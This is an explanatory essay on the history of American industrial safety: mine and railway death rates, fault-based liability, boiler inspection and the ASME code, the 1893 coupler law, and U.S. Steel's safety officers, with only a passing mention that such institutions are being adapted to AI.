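# Safety officers, safety culture and technical standards: what factories, cars and aviation developed, and what carries over to AI

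## How dangerous work and travel were, and the main kinds of safety institution

Industrial safety is the effort to prevent deaths and injuries from the machines, buildings and vehicles people use for work and travel. Before the 1880s, Americans put little organised effort into it and kept only fragmentary records of injuries. Over the next century, factories, railways, car makers and airlines acquired safety institutions, including staff who look for dangers, legally binding technical standards, accident investigators, confidential reporting of mistakes and safety duties that extend to suppliers. More recently, lawmakers and companies have begun to adapt some of these institutions to artificial intelligence.

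American mining became much safer over the twentieth century. Around 1900, about 300 of every 100,000 miners died at work each year. By 2001, when the historian Mark Aldrich published *History of Workplace Safety in the United States*, the figure was about nine. Over thirty years in the mines, a miner's chance of dying at work would be roughly one in twelve at the older rate and about one in 370 at the newer one.

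Safety institutions were only part of the reason for that improvement. Aldrich also points to the move from underground to strip mining and, in factories, to electric power and a steadier workforce with fewer beginners. British miners and railwaymen did the same jobs at the same time and died much less often, so the initial death rates were not inevitable.

| Deaths per thousand workers per year (Aldrich) | Earlier | Later |
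|---|---|---|
| American anthracite (hard coal) miners | 3.29 (1890–94) | 3.13 (1900–04) |
| American bituminous (soft coal) miners | 2.52 (1890–94) | 3.53 (1900–04) |
| British miners | 1.61 (1890–94) | 1.28 (1900–04) |
| American trainmen | 8.52 (1889) | 7.35 (1901) |
| British trainmen | 4.26 (1889) | 2.21 (1901) |

Geology and prices explain a good part of the gap. British coal was deep and expensive, so mine owners took out nearly all of it and packed waste rock into the space to hold up the roof. The men worked close together, where a foreman could watch them, and did little blasting. American coal was shallow and cheap, so owners left pillars of it to support the roof. Each miner worked in a separate room out of the foreman's sight, did a lot of blasting, and was usually paid by the ton. American railways covered long distances with little traffic, so companies built them cheaply and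 installed few signals. The resulting derailments and collisions endangered passengers as well as crews. Trainmen also had to step between moving freight cars to couple them and ride on the cars to work the brakes.

### How injury rates work

A count of deaths means little without the number of people at risk. Statisticians divide either by workers, which gives deaths per thousand or per hundred thousand a year, or by time, which gives deaths per million hours worked. The second measure is fairer when one trade works longer hours than another. Converting between them takes one extra number, the length of the working year, for which Aldrich uses 2,000 hours. For the anthracite miners of 1900–04:

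3.13 deaths ÷ (1,000 workers × 2,000 hours) × 1,000,000 ≈ 1.6 deaths per million hours

The American steel industry had 0.40 deaths per million hours in 1910–13, so an hour in an anthracite mine was about four times as deadly as an hour in a steel mill. This ratio assumes that miners worked 2,000 hours a year. If they worked 3,000, their rate was about 1.0 and the ratio was about two and a half.

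Injury rates are even less reliable, because they depend on whether people report injuries. The economists Fishback and Kantor (2000), in the appendixes to *A Prelude to the Welfare State*, compared official counts from before and after American states adopted workers' compensation, under which employers pay a set amount for every injury, regardless of fault. The number of serious non-fatal accidents on record rose two- to tenfold, while recorded deaths did not jump. Accident counts presumably rose because people now had a reason to report, not because work had suddenly become several times more dangerous. Deaths are therefore a more reliable measure for comparisons over decades.

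Official figures undercounted even deaths. The lawyer Crystal Eastman (1910), in *Work-Accidents and the Law*, traced every fatal work accident in Allegheny County, the district around Pittsburgh, from July 1906 to June 1907. She found 526, of which 260 happened in and around industrial establishments. Pennsylvania's factory inspector listed 295 such deaths in the entire state for a year that half overlapped with hers.

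### Why accidents cost employers so little

An injured worker around 1900 could sue. The common law, the body of rules that judges build up through their decisions, obliged an employer to take "due care": to provide a reasonably safe workplace, sound equipment, competent colleagues and proper warnings. The worker had to prove that the employer had failed in this and that the failure had caused the injury. Even then the employer escaped by establishing any one of three defences, which Fishback and Kantor illustrate in their chapter *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*:

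- Assumption of risk. A steeplejack who fell from a steeple had known the danger when he took the job.
- The fellow-servant rule. A miner hurt in a roof fall could not normally collect if another miner had propped the roof badly.
- Contributory negligence. A motorman who took a turn too fast and hit a wall had only himself to blame.

Witt, in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, uses the phrase "unholy trinity" for the three doctrines, which overlapped in practice. American Heritage recounts the case of Farwell, an engineer who lost his right hand when a switchman's negligence sent his engine off the track. To decide the case, the Massachusetts Supreme Court adopted the fellow-servant rule from Britain. It justified the rule by reasoning that Farwell had assumed the risk when he freely chose the job at good pay.

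Suing an employer was also difficult in practice. The only witnesses were usually the foreman and the victim's workmates, and *A Short History of Private and Public Activities* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1985) notes that anyone who testified against the employer risked dismissal. Trials in congested districts came two or three years after the suit began. Eastman describes a labourer she calls Adam Rogalas, who died when a floor loaded with grain gave way above him. A building inspector testified that the supports were obviously inadequate. Rogalas's pregnant wife, left with four children, refused $400 from the company's claim agent and sued for $20,000. She took in washing and begged at her church door while she waited. When the case came to trial, the judge instructed the jury to find for the company.

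Most families never reached court. Fishback and Kantor tabulated what employers paid after fatal accidents in eight samples of workers, five of them limited to married men. The share of families who received nothing ranged from 22% in Minnesota to 61% in Illinois and averaged about 43%. Including the families who received nothing, the mean payment was about 56% of one year's earnings. This agrees with Aldrich's figure of half a year's pay, and with the figure of about a year's income that Fishback, writing alone, gives for only the families who received something. Of the 235 widows' families whose outcome Eastman could trace, 59 received nothing and another 65 received $100 or less, roughly the price of a funeral.

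Some employers surely cheated these families of what the law owed them, but accidents cost employers little largely because the law tied payment to fault. In the studies of accident causes that Fishback and Kantor gathered, employers were at fault in 0.2% to 47.8% of cases. If everyone had followed the law strictly, more than half of the victims would have received nothing, so the figure of 43% is, if anything, low.

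Richard Posner and William Landes, two scholars of law and economics, defend that system. In Fishback and Kantor's account, they argue that a negligence rule makes employers take every precaution that is worth its cost. Suppose a $50 machine guard removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a man who would have earned another $10,000. An employer who leaves it off is negligent and liable, because the guard costs less than the expected loss of $100. Workers bear the risks that are not worth preventing, but on this argument they know about those risks and can ask for higher wages and buy insurance.

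The argument holds only if the employer pays the full loss. If the family of a man on $500 a year gets half a year's pay, the same accident costs the company $250, the expected cost is $2.50, and the $50 guard is a bad investment. Dangerous jobs did pay somewhat more, according to Fishback, but workers had few ways to use the extra money to buy insurance. Over half of the dead men whose wages Eastman could establish had earned less than $15 a week, the minimum, according to a companion study, for keeping a family of five physically fit.

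Eastman therefore wanted employers to pay a fixed, unavoidable charge for every death and injury. She thought they were, like most people, "held closely in the grip of economic motives" rather than especially wicked, so reformers had to change employers' financial incentives.

### Hazards, near misses, standards and certification

One of Eastman's cases helps define the terms used here. On 4 December 1906 a young ironworker, James Brand in her account, was crossing a scaffold to reach his work on a Pittsburgh bridge when a plank broke and he fell 35 feet to his death. Frost and dirt had worked several inches into the wood at the break, and people who examined the pieces judged that the crack was at least two weeks old.

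A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not it has done so yet. The cracked plank was a hazard for those two weeks. An accident is an unintended event that does harm, such as the fall. A near miss is an event that caused no harm but easily could have. If the plank had sagged under another man the day before and he had jumped clear, that would have been a near miss. Hazards and near misses matter because they come before the accident, when a company can still prevent it.

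A technical standard is an agreed written specification for how people should build, test or manage something. Its contents can include definitions, dimensions, test methods and management practices, according to *Revised Circular A-119* (2016), in which the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to use standards. A standard is compulsory only when a law or contract requires people to follow it.

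There are two basic kinds of standard, design and performance, which *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) illustrates with a water pipe. A design standard might require copper of a certain thickness and diameter. A performance standard would state the pressure the pipe must withstand and the test for it, and leave the material to the manufacturer. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, though it adds that many standards mix the two.

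The preference for performance standards makes sense for innovation, but it makes safety depend on choosing the right test. An inspector can check a copper pipe with a gauge, but a pressure test protects people only if pressure is what bursts pipes in real houses. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of an electrical safety standard for a coffee pot that covers the cord but not the heating element, so every pot might pass and still be dangerous.

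Certification is a formal finding that a product or an organisation meets a standard. What separates its three kinds is who makes the finding:

- The maker, who knows the product best and has the most to gain from a pass.
- An independent outside body with no stake in the sale.
- A government regulator, where the law requires it.

*Conformity Assessment Approaches*, on the American standards site StandardsPortal, uses "certification" only for an outside body's finding of conformity, though everyday usage is looser. It calls the maker's own finding a "supplier's declaration of conformity". *Learn the Basics*, an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lists the buyer as a possible checker.

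### Six kinds of institution

The safety institutions that developed after 1890 work in quite different ways, and a company or industry can have one without the others.

- A price on accidents. Workers' compensation makes each injury a cost to the business, so that prevention starts to pay.
- A rule. A technical standard with legal force, such as those for steam boilers, railway couplers and later cars, takes a known danger out of the maker's discretion.
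- A role. A safety officer is a person whose job is to find hazards and get them fixed, whatever the exact title; American steel mills were early employers of such people.
- A way of learning. Investigators take accidents apart to find their causes, and confidential reporting schemes collect near misses from the people who saw them.
- A culture, meaning the shared values and habits that decide how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. The term spread after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986.
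- A duty over suppliers, which makes the company that sells the finished product answer for parts and labour that it bought from others.

### What it takes for an institution to transfer

An institution works in a new field if the conditions that made it work in the old one hold there too, and those conditions are harder to copy than the job title or the paperwork.

Accident compensation changes what an employer does only if the employer's costs rise and fall with its own accidents, and this condition did not always hold even in the industries that compensation was designed for. According to Aldrich, large firms responded to the new costs, but small firms paid essentially the same insurance premium whatever their record, and the laws had little effect on them. *Progressive Ideas*, a chapter of the Department of Labor's history of American safety regulation, is more sceptical about the financial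 incentive in general, because premiums were so low that a good rating saved an employer little. It gives more credit to the insurers' inspectors, who visited plants and helped to get rid of unsafe practices. Compensation therefore did some of its good through inspections, which its designers had not stressed, and a copy that kept the premiums but dropped the inspectors might do very little.

Each of the other kinds of institution also depends on certain conditions. Somebody must understand a danger well enough to write a rule about it, and somebody must be able to revise the rule when the machines change. Wisconsin set up an expert commission in 1911 partly because only the legislature could change the old factory laws. Rules also need enough competent inspectors. Early state inspectors were often political appointees who, the Office of Technology Assessment found, could miss even the most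 obvious hazards, and as late as 1968 most states employed more game wardens than safety inspectors. A safety officer needs enough authority to stop a job or spend money. Reporting works only where people can speak without losing their livelihood, and Pittsburgh's witnesses could not. A buyer's duty over its suppliers works only if the buyer can find out what they are doing.

It can also be hard to tell whether a safety institution worked. Firms that belonged to the National Safety Council, an American association founded in the 1910s to spread safety practice, reportedly had much lower injury rates than other firms. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it at least as likely that safe firms joined the council as that joining made firms safe.

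## Steam boilers and railway couplers: technical standards become law

Federal safety regulation in the United States began with steamboats. Their boilers kept exploding, usually at or near a dock, so Congress passed an inspection law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852.

Under the 1838 law, federal judges appointed inspectors to examine each boiler twice a year. The law set no criteria for passing, and the inspectors' only pay was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The 1852 law created a federal inspection service, paid for by the government, and specified a test. Once a year, an inspector filled the boiler with water and pumped it up to one and a half times its working pressure, which the law capped at 110 pounds per square inch. Builders had to use iron plate stamped with its quality and fit a safety valve in a locked case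 to prevent tampering by the crew.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Averaging their yearly rates gives this series:

| Western steamboats, per billion person-miles | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–37, no federal law | 35 | 272 |
| 1838–52, first law | 10 | 114 |
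| 1853–60, second law | 2.3 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect. The second row shows an improvement after it, but explosions per mile were already falling. After 1852, boilers exploded at a little over a third of the rate expected from the earlier trend. Some of that reduction may be due to the "doctor pump", which spread just before the 1852 law and kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat stood at a dock. Even so, the law very probably saved lives, and Langlois and colleagues give particular credit to the pressure test.

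The test rested on research from the 1830s, when the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. The institute's experimenters slowly raised the pressure in a boiler in an abandoned quarry until it exploded, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. This showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler, not only a sudden jump as many steamboat men believed, so a pressure limit was worth enforcing.

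### Insurers as inspectors

On land, a private company did much of the boiler inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, the year after the steamboat Sultana exploded, as Design World recounts. Hartford inspected the boilers it insured. Because it had to pay when one exploded, it had a good reason to find cracks before they caused an explosion, unlike an inspector whose income came from the owner's $5 fee.

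In January 1871, the Hartford company's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). That is roughly one dangerous defect for every six boilers.

Insurers could do little about owners who bought no insurance. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in 1881 that Hartford had counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths nationwide in 1880, and that sawmills and other woodworking mills were the worst group. An article in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes gives 157 explosions in cities and towns and 1,985 in country districts between 1886 and 1896, although the cities had far more steam power. Its author had watched state legislatures reject inspection laws as too hard on makers and buyers of portable boilers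 for farms and oil wells.

### From Brockton to a national code

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A Hartford manager found no carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover", according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015).

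A crack in a lap seam, where the edges of two plates overlap, grows over many years, and hammer tests do not reveal it, according to Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery. More inspections would therefore not have helped. The practical answer is a design rule against building boilers with lap seams.

Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, over manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference". A five-man Board of Boiler Rules published its rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The rules were short and included a 25 psi limit for cast-iron boilers and requirements for plugs and rivets.

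Other states then wrote their own rules, each with its own stamp. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps. Manufacturers now had a commercial reason to want a single rule, even a strict one. Edward Meier, who proposed the ASME code in 1911, was president of both ASME and a boiler company, and ASME chose a former member of the Massachusetts board to chair the committee. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 small pages.

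### How the code works

The basic calculation for a boiler's cylindrical shell is short. Steam pressure tries to split the cylinder lengthwise, and the stress on the wall equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. The designer keeps that stress far below what the seam can bear:

allowed pressure = (plate strength × seam efficiency × thickness) ÷ (radius × safety factor)

Seam efficiency is the strength of the joint as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. Take a typical western steamboat boiler, 42 inches across with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Suppose that the plate breaks at 50,000 psi, the seam is 70% as strong as the plate, and the safety factor is five:

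(50,000 × 0.70 × 0.25) ÷ (21 × 5) ≈ 83 psi

In theory this boiler would burst at about 417 psi. The margin covers what the designer cannot know, such as a flaw in the plate, a bad rivet or years of rust. If corrosion eats away a fifth of the wall, the margin falls from five to four, so somebody has to keep measuring the wall after the boiler leaves the factory.

The formula also fails if the plate is weaker than labeled, so the code specifies approved materials. The version in Wisconsin Legislature documents also requires a manufacturer to hold an ASME certificate before stamping a boiler as compliant with the code. For each boiler, the manufacturer signs a data report certifying that the work complied, and a qualified inspector countersigns it.

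The inspector is independent of the manufacturer but usually works for a private firm. The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR* defines an authorised inspector as an employee of an authorised insurance company. After a satisfactory inspection, the insurer reports to the state, which issues a certificate giving the maximum pressure, so Hartford's old method became part of public law.

Moggridge, an official at Britain's Board of Trade, classified 68 boiler explosions in 1913–14. Corrosion and other deterioration caused 20, bad design or excessive pressure 19, and faulty workmanship or materials 12. A code with inspectors can address these causes, which account for three quarters of the explosions. It can do less about the nine that Moggridge attributed to ignorant or neglectful attendants. Inspection also did not prevent every failure, since public bodies had been inspecting 29 of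 the 68 boilers.

The same records are a reason for caution about how much credit to give the American boiler code. Boiler explosions killed an average of 26 people a year in Britain from 1882 to 1914, when the law relied mainly on official inquiries after explosions, with costs charged to those at fault. The United States had ten times as many deaths in 1880. Later American figures do not settle how much the code helped, because the 2,087 "incidents" that the National Board, the boiler inspectors' association, counted in 1996 include far more than explosions. There is better evidence that the steamboat law of 1852 worked than that the code did.

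### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

ASME is a private society, so its code becomes compulsory when a public body adopts it under powers granted by a legislature. The Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules* directs the board to write its own rules or "adopt rules formulated by a recognized engineering organization". Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The state's rule names the standard, usually in a particular edition, and the standard then binds people as if the state had written it. When ASME revises the code, a state has to adopt the new edition for it to become law there. Wisconsin does so by amending its rules, with the Attorney General's consent.

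Engineers can therefore update the technical details without legislators having to study them. The obvious worry is that manufacturers sit on the committee that in effect writes the law. In 1916 ASME gave governments a formal voice by creating a conference committee made up only of representatives from states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to.

Even with uniform wording, a state could still distrust another state's inspectors. Seven chief inspectors founded the National Board in 1919 to fix this, aiming for "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". States agreed to accept a boiler that a qualified inspector had checked during construction, without adding their own requirements. Adoption was slow, and Alabama did not pass its boiler law until 2000.

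The method spread well beyond boilers. *A Short History of Private and Public Activities* records that in 1971 the new federal workplace safety agency turned voluntary standards from the American National Standards Institute into regulations. The European Union uses a looser version of this method, the harmonised standard, while in the United States a government agency sets car safety standards.

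### Couplers, brakes and the Act of 1893

Railway workers faced a more frequent danger when coupling freight cars. A trainman stepped between the cars, guided an iron link into a socket as they met, and then secured it with a pin. According to McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, people judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost.

Inventors had already solved the mechanical problem. By about 1887 George Westinghouse had an air brake that worked on long freight trains and could replace hand brakes. Ely Janney had developed a coupler that locked when two cars met. But freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, and an automatic coupler was useful only if the next car had one that fitted. In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (summarised in Past Paper Hero's *Johnson v. S. Pac. Co*), an engine had a Janney coupler and a dining car had a Miller hook.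 The two would not couple, so Johnson stepped between them and lost his hand.

State laws had made the coupler problem worse by encouraging different couplers in different states, according to *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (McChord, 1913), a speech by a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. The Commission's first accident statistics, published in 1889–90, showed how dangerous coupling and braking were, and Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in 1893.

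The Act set a performance standard for couplers, which had to lock automatically on impact and release without workers going between the cars. Congress gave the railways' own association ninety days to choose a standard height for the drawbar, the part that carries the coupler, which the Commission would then enforce. If the association failed to choose, the Commission would set the height itself. A violation cost $100. An injured worker no longer lost his case for having "assumed the risk" of illegal equipment, even if he had known about it.

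The rule for brakes was less well drafted. It required a "sufficient" number of cars with power brakes, which McChord reports was too vague to enforce. In 1903 Congress replaced "sufficient" with a minimum of 50%, which the Commission later raised to 85%.

### How much the Act did

| Deaths per thousand trainmen per year (Aldrich) | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
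| American, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| American, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| British, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| British, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

The American death rate from coupling fell by more than half, nearly to the British rate. The first figure, 1.73, is probably for 1893, because the yearly figures McDonald reproduces give exactly that number for that year.

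Those counts complicate the case for the Act. The death rate had already fallen to 1.13 in 1894 and 0.91 in 1897, before the deadline for couplers and brakes, which the Commission extended from January 1898 to August 1900. Some of the early fall may be due to slack business, since railways employed almost 20,000 fewer trainmen in 1894 than the year before, and Aldrich notes that safety tended to worsen in booms. Railways had also begun fitting the equipment in 1888 because it raised productivity. By McChord's figures, about 300,000 of the country's 1.3 million cars and engines had automatic couplers when the Act passed.

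Injury rates are better evidence that the law helped. Coupling injuries per thousand trainmen fell from about 49 in 1893 to 28 in 1899. The final deadline then passed, and by 1901 the rate was 11. Changes in reporting probably don't explain the drop, because reporting was thought to be improving, which would have raised the count. The railways would probably have adopted automatic couplers eventually, but brakemen needed the slow companies to adopt them sooner and all companies' equipment to be compatible, and the Act required both.

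The American law did much less for trainmen's overall safety. Their death rate from all causes fell by 14% between 1889 and 1901, while the rate in Britain, which the law did not cover, fell by almost half. Congress later passed many more rules about locomotives and freight cars. Aldrich judges that most did a little good but that their combined effect was small, because they dealt with rather minor risks.

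Boilers and couplers were unusually well suited to technical standards. Engineers understood the physical failures that killed people and had remedies that had worked in tests or in service. Inspectors could also tell by examining a boiler or car whether it complied. The Commission appointed its first equipment inspector in 1899 and had 31 by 1913. Between 1904 and 1911, the number of defective cars per thousand inspected fell from about 312 to 45.

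Collisions were harder to prevent. Federal investigators had examined 47 of them by the time of McChord's speech, and 23 came from mistakes such as misreading an order or a watch, or forgetting to keep clear of another train. No gauge could detect such mistakes in advance. After one head-on collision, a trainmaster testified that crews habitually ignored the braking rule involved and that he had known this all along. McChord wanted automatic signals and stops, but he also placed great hope in the safety committees that many railways had recently set up among their employees.

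## American steel mills and the first safety officers

Safety committees like the ones McChord admired on the railways were also new in the steel industry, which badly needed them. In 1906 accidents at U.S. Steel's South Chicago plant killed 46 workers and permanently disabled 368, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Occupational Safety and Health*. The journalist William Hard made the plant notorious the next year with his article "Making Steel and Killing Men". In one accident he described, a ladle lacked proper lugs, so a crane hook was holding it by the rim. The hook slipped, and the molten slag burned a man to death. Hard thought the company knew how to prevent such accidents but had little reason to, because it had only a one-in-five chance of having to pay a dead man's family, as the Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations* recounts.

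Employers commonly blamed about 95% of accidents on careless workers. Crystal Eastman tested that belief in her research on Allegheny County, which was part of the Pittsburgh Survey, a study of the city's living and working conditions sponsored by the Russell Sage Foundation. In a speech of May 1910, published by Speaking While Female as *Work Accidents and Employers' Liability* (1910), she attributed roughly 30% of the deaths to the dead man or a workmate, 30% to the employer or a manager, 10% to both sides, and the remaining 30% to nobody. Blame was less clear-cut even in the first group, because 47 of the 132 deaths she attributed to the victim involved people who were very young, inexperienced or physically vulnerable.

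### U.S. Steel's programme

Several of U.S. Steel's subsidiaries had safety programmes before the parent company existed. Their safety officials began meeting annually in 1906, and in 1908 the company created a central Committee of Safety. Elbert Gary, the head of the company, told the committee to cut the accident rate as much as possible, according to the Department of Labor's *The Job Safety Law of 1970*. The committee could inspect plants, set rules for them and advise their managers. The company spent about $750,000 a year on safety improvements.

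Gary's company had several reasons to improve safety. The Department of Labor mentions bad publicity, the growth of unions, better accident records and weak competition, which left money to spare. *Liberalism at Work*, a critical history of American workplace regulation, puts more weight on the unions, arguing that steel makers wanted to keep them out and feared that accidents would make workers militant. In 1910 U.S. Steel also started a voluntary accident relief plan, the first large private plan of its kind in the country, which paid injured workers and bereaved families regardless of fault.

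### What the safety men did

People called the chief safety inspectors "safety men". U.S. Steel chose inspectors who knew the machinery and sent them through the plants building by building. The inspectors recorded worn floors, badly piled material, loose planks, windows too dirty to let in light, and unsafe habits among the workers. The central committee forwarded each report to the plant's managers, who had thirty days to report what they had done about it. If the managers objected to a recommendation, members of the committee went to see for themselves.

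Much of the resulting work was construction. Iron Age's *Prevention of Accidents* describes a walkway built beside an open-hearth furnace building so that the boys who worked the cranes could escape if a ladle of hot metal spilled. Workers could also stop a mill's engine from push buttons around the building, which mattered because a man caught in a machine was usually hurt worse the longer it ran.

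Each plant also had committees of managers, foremen and ordinary workmen. A workmen's committee usually had three members, who toured the plant at least once a month on full pay and reported defects in writing. Membership rotated so that every man would eventually serve. The corporate committee received 6,000 safety suggestions and adopted 90% of them, according to the Department of Labor. The foremen's committees investigated serious accidents and could recommend dismissing careless men, which must have made some witnesses reluctant to talk.

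Training was difficult because many workers spoke little English. From 1906 to 1910, immigrants at the South Chicago plant had twice the accident rate of English speakers. *Safety Movement, Employment Management, and Labor* (Ueno, 1994) describes how the safety men there came to think that safety guards would achieve little unless the company also changed how it hired and managed people. In January 1913 the company merged its safety and employment departments under Arthur Young, one of these safety men.

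Safety men also kept statistics, and a simple count of accidents could mislead them. Chaney (1922), in *Causes and Prevention of Accidents in the Iron and Steel Industry, 1910-1919*, a federal study, therefore used a severity rate as well. It charged 6,000 lost days for a death, 4,000 for a lost arm and smaller amounts for lesser injuries:

severity rate = days charged ÷ hours worked × 1,000

Suppose a factory's workers put in 2.75 million hours in a year, and one man dies, another loses an arm and minor injuries cost 500 days. The severity rate is 10,500 days ÷ 2,750,000 hours × 1,000, or about 3.8 days per 1,000 hours. In one of Chaney's comparisons, machine building had slightly more accidents per million hours than a steel plant (39.3 against 38.1), but a much lower severity rate (1.8 against 7.0).

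### How much authority they had

U.S. Steel's inspectors reported directly to the central committee, so a plant manager could not simply suppress a critical report. The inspectors' known duties were to inspect, recommend and check. Any worker near a push button could stop an engine, but there is no evidence that a safety man could shut down a mill because he thought the process was too dangerous.

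The safety officer's position was often weaker elsewhere and stayed weak for decades. American safety directors ranked below plant and personnel managers before 1970, according to *Liberalism at Work*. A union member told Congress that his plant's safety committee could easily get minor things fixed but had trouble getting expensive repairs made.

Engineers objected that many safety men were not engineers. In Ueno's (1997) account, the engineers held that only safety devices could prevent accidents, and that designing them was an engineering problem. The safety men replied that guards could prevent only a few percent of accidents and that the rest required education. Some engineers gradually came to agree, especially in the Association of Iron and Steel Electrical Engineers, which backed the safety men's plan for a national organisation. It was founded in 1913 as the National Council for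 Industrial Safety and renamed the National Safety Council a year later. Its first president, the chief attorney of Illinois Steel (the U.S. Steel subsidiary that ran the South Chicago plant), was neither an engineer nor a safety man.

### When a death cost $2,000 instead of $200

In 1908 Congress passed a liability law for railway workers in interstate commerce, which sharply limited employers' defences in court. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200 before the law and $2,000 after it.

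At the 1901 average for American railway workers of 2.5 deaths per thousand a year, a railway with 10,000 workers would have 25 deaths a year. These would cost it $5,000 at the old price of $200 per death and $50,000 at the new price of $2,000. Iron Age's steel-mill prices give a rough idea of which safety measures would be worth buying, if interest and upkeep come to 10% of the purchase price each year. A measure pays for itself when the deaths it prevents each year would have cost the railway more than the measure's interest and upkeep.

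| Measure and price | Yearly cost | Deaths it must prevent per year at $200 each | At $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape walkway, $6,200 | $620 | 3.1 | 0.31 |
| Subway under tracks, $12,000 | $1,200 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Overhead walks, $30,000 | $3,000 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Automatic engine stops, $50,000 | $5,000 | 25 | 2.5 |

To pay for themselves, the engine stops would have had to prevent every death on the railway at the old price, but only one in ten at the new price. If each measure had prevented exactly one death a year, none would have paid for itself before 1908, and only the walkway and the subway would have done so afterwards.

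The example leaves out injuries, damaged equipment and lost time, which strengthen the case for safety. But $2,000 was still less than three years' pay for a man earning $15 a week. A railway could save money by not spending $3,000 a year on a measure that prevented one death a year.

State compensation laws gave other industries a similar incentive. In 1910, New York passed one for dangerous trades, which a commission that included Eastman had proposed. The bill offered a dead worker's family four years' wages, up to $3,000, and an injured worker half pay for up to eight years. New York's highest court struck the law down in 1911, but Wisconsin adopted a lasting system that year. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states passed compensation laws. Large companies supported them, partly because a fixed payment was more predictable than a lawsuit. Unions had long preferred to keep the right to sue,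 and the miners' leader John Mitchell doubted that employers would remove hazards just to get lower premiums.

Aldrich credits the higher cost of accidents with starting the modern concern for safety, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because U.S. Steel set up its central committee before any of these state laws took effect. The laws probably did more to spread safety departments than to create them. Steel and machinery firms increased their safety efforts after the laws passed, and in 1912 Wisconsin hired a safety expert from International Harvester to help other employers set up programmes.

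### Why the steel mills became safer

| American steel industry, per million hours worked (Aldrich) | 1910–13 | 1937–39 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.40 | 0.13 | 68% |
| Injuries | 44.1 | 11.7 | 73% |

Individual companies reported large improvements much sooner. U.S. Steel's accident rate fell by 43% within a few years, Inland Steel's by 55% and Jones and Laughlin's by 71%. But these companies had appointed safety staff, bought new equipment and started committees at about the same time, so their totals don't show how much each change contributed.

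Electrification and lower labour turnover would have made factories safer even without safety departments. Electric motors replaced the belts and shafts that had carried power through the building, and electric light made hazards easier to see. Chaney found that accident rates nearly always fell when mills hired fewer new men. Rates also fell during slumps, because mills laid off their least reliable workers first.

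These rival causes explain part of the improvement but probably not most of it. In his book *Safety First*, Aldrich allows for labour turnover and working hours and estimates that safety technology and practices cut American manufacturing injuries by about 3.7% a year from 1926 to 1945, or by about half over the whole period. The recorded injury rate fell by only 23% over that time because wartime production brought in many inexperienced workers.

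Blast furnaces provide more direct evidence. Molten metal sometimes burst through a furnace wall, and one such "breakout" killed 14 men. As companies built stronger furnaces, breakouts almost stopped in the group that Chaney followed. This cut the furnaces' severity rate by 19.6 days per thousand hours between 1906 and 1913. Injuries from handling tools and objects, which depended much more on personal care, accounted for a fall of only 2.4 days. Stronger walls can explain that difference in a way that electric light and a steadier workforce cannot.

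Small firms improved less. Their insurance premiums gave them little incentive, and they found safety equipment harder to afford. Iron Age reported that a factory inspector ordered one small western company to install $70,000 worth of devices, which would have crippled it had he not agreed to let it install them gradually. In the late 1940s, a federal survey of Cook County, which includes Chicago, still found workers at risk in smaller plants. Those plants employed almost half of the county's workers.

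### Heinrich and the careless worker

The most famous numbers on the safety men's side of the argument came from Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at the Travelers insurance company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts, 10% to unsafe conditions and 2% to unpreventable causes. He also claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. This ratio became known as the accident pyramid. TU Delft's *History of Safety Science* points out that Heinrich did not disclose the data behind it.

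Heinrich's 88% figure depends on giving each accident one main cause. Eastman described a boy, whom she calls Angelo Guira, who worked a lever at the end of a trough for red-hot steel pipes. One pipe struck another and drove it through his body. He had been sitting down, which the day foreman had called dangerous but the night foreman allowed. The company put up a guard plate only after he died. A clerk using Heinrich's categories could correctly record an unsafe act, even though a plate would have saved the boy whether he sat or stood.

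It is more useful to ask what would have prevented an accident than who caused it. Chaney reports that when safety committees reviewed severe accidents this way, they judged that engineering could have prevented 57% of one group and 65% of another. Engineering could help even when a worker swung a hammer carelessly. One company greatly reduced its many injuries from flying nails by buying hammers with corrugated faces.

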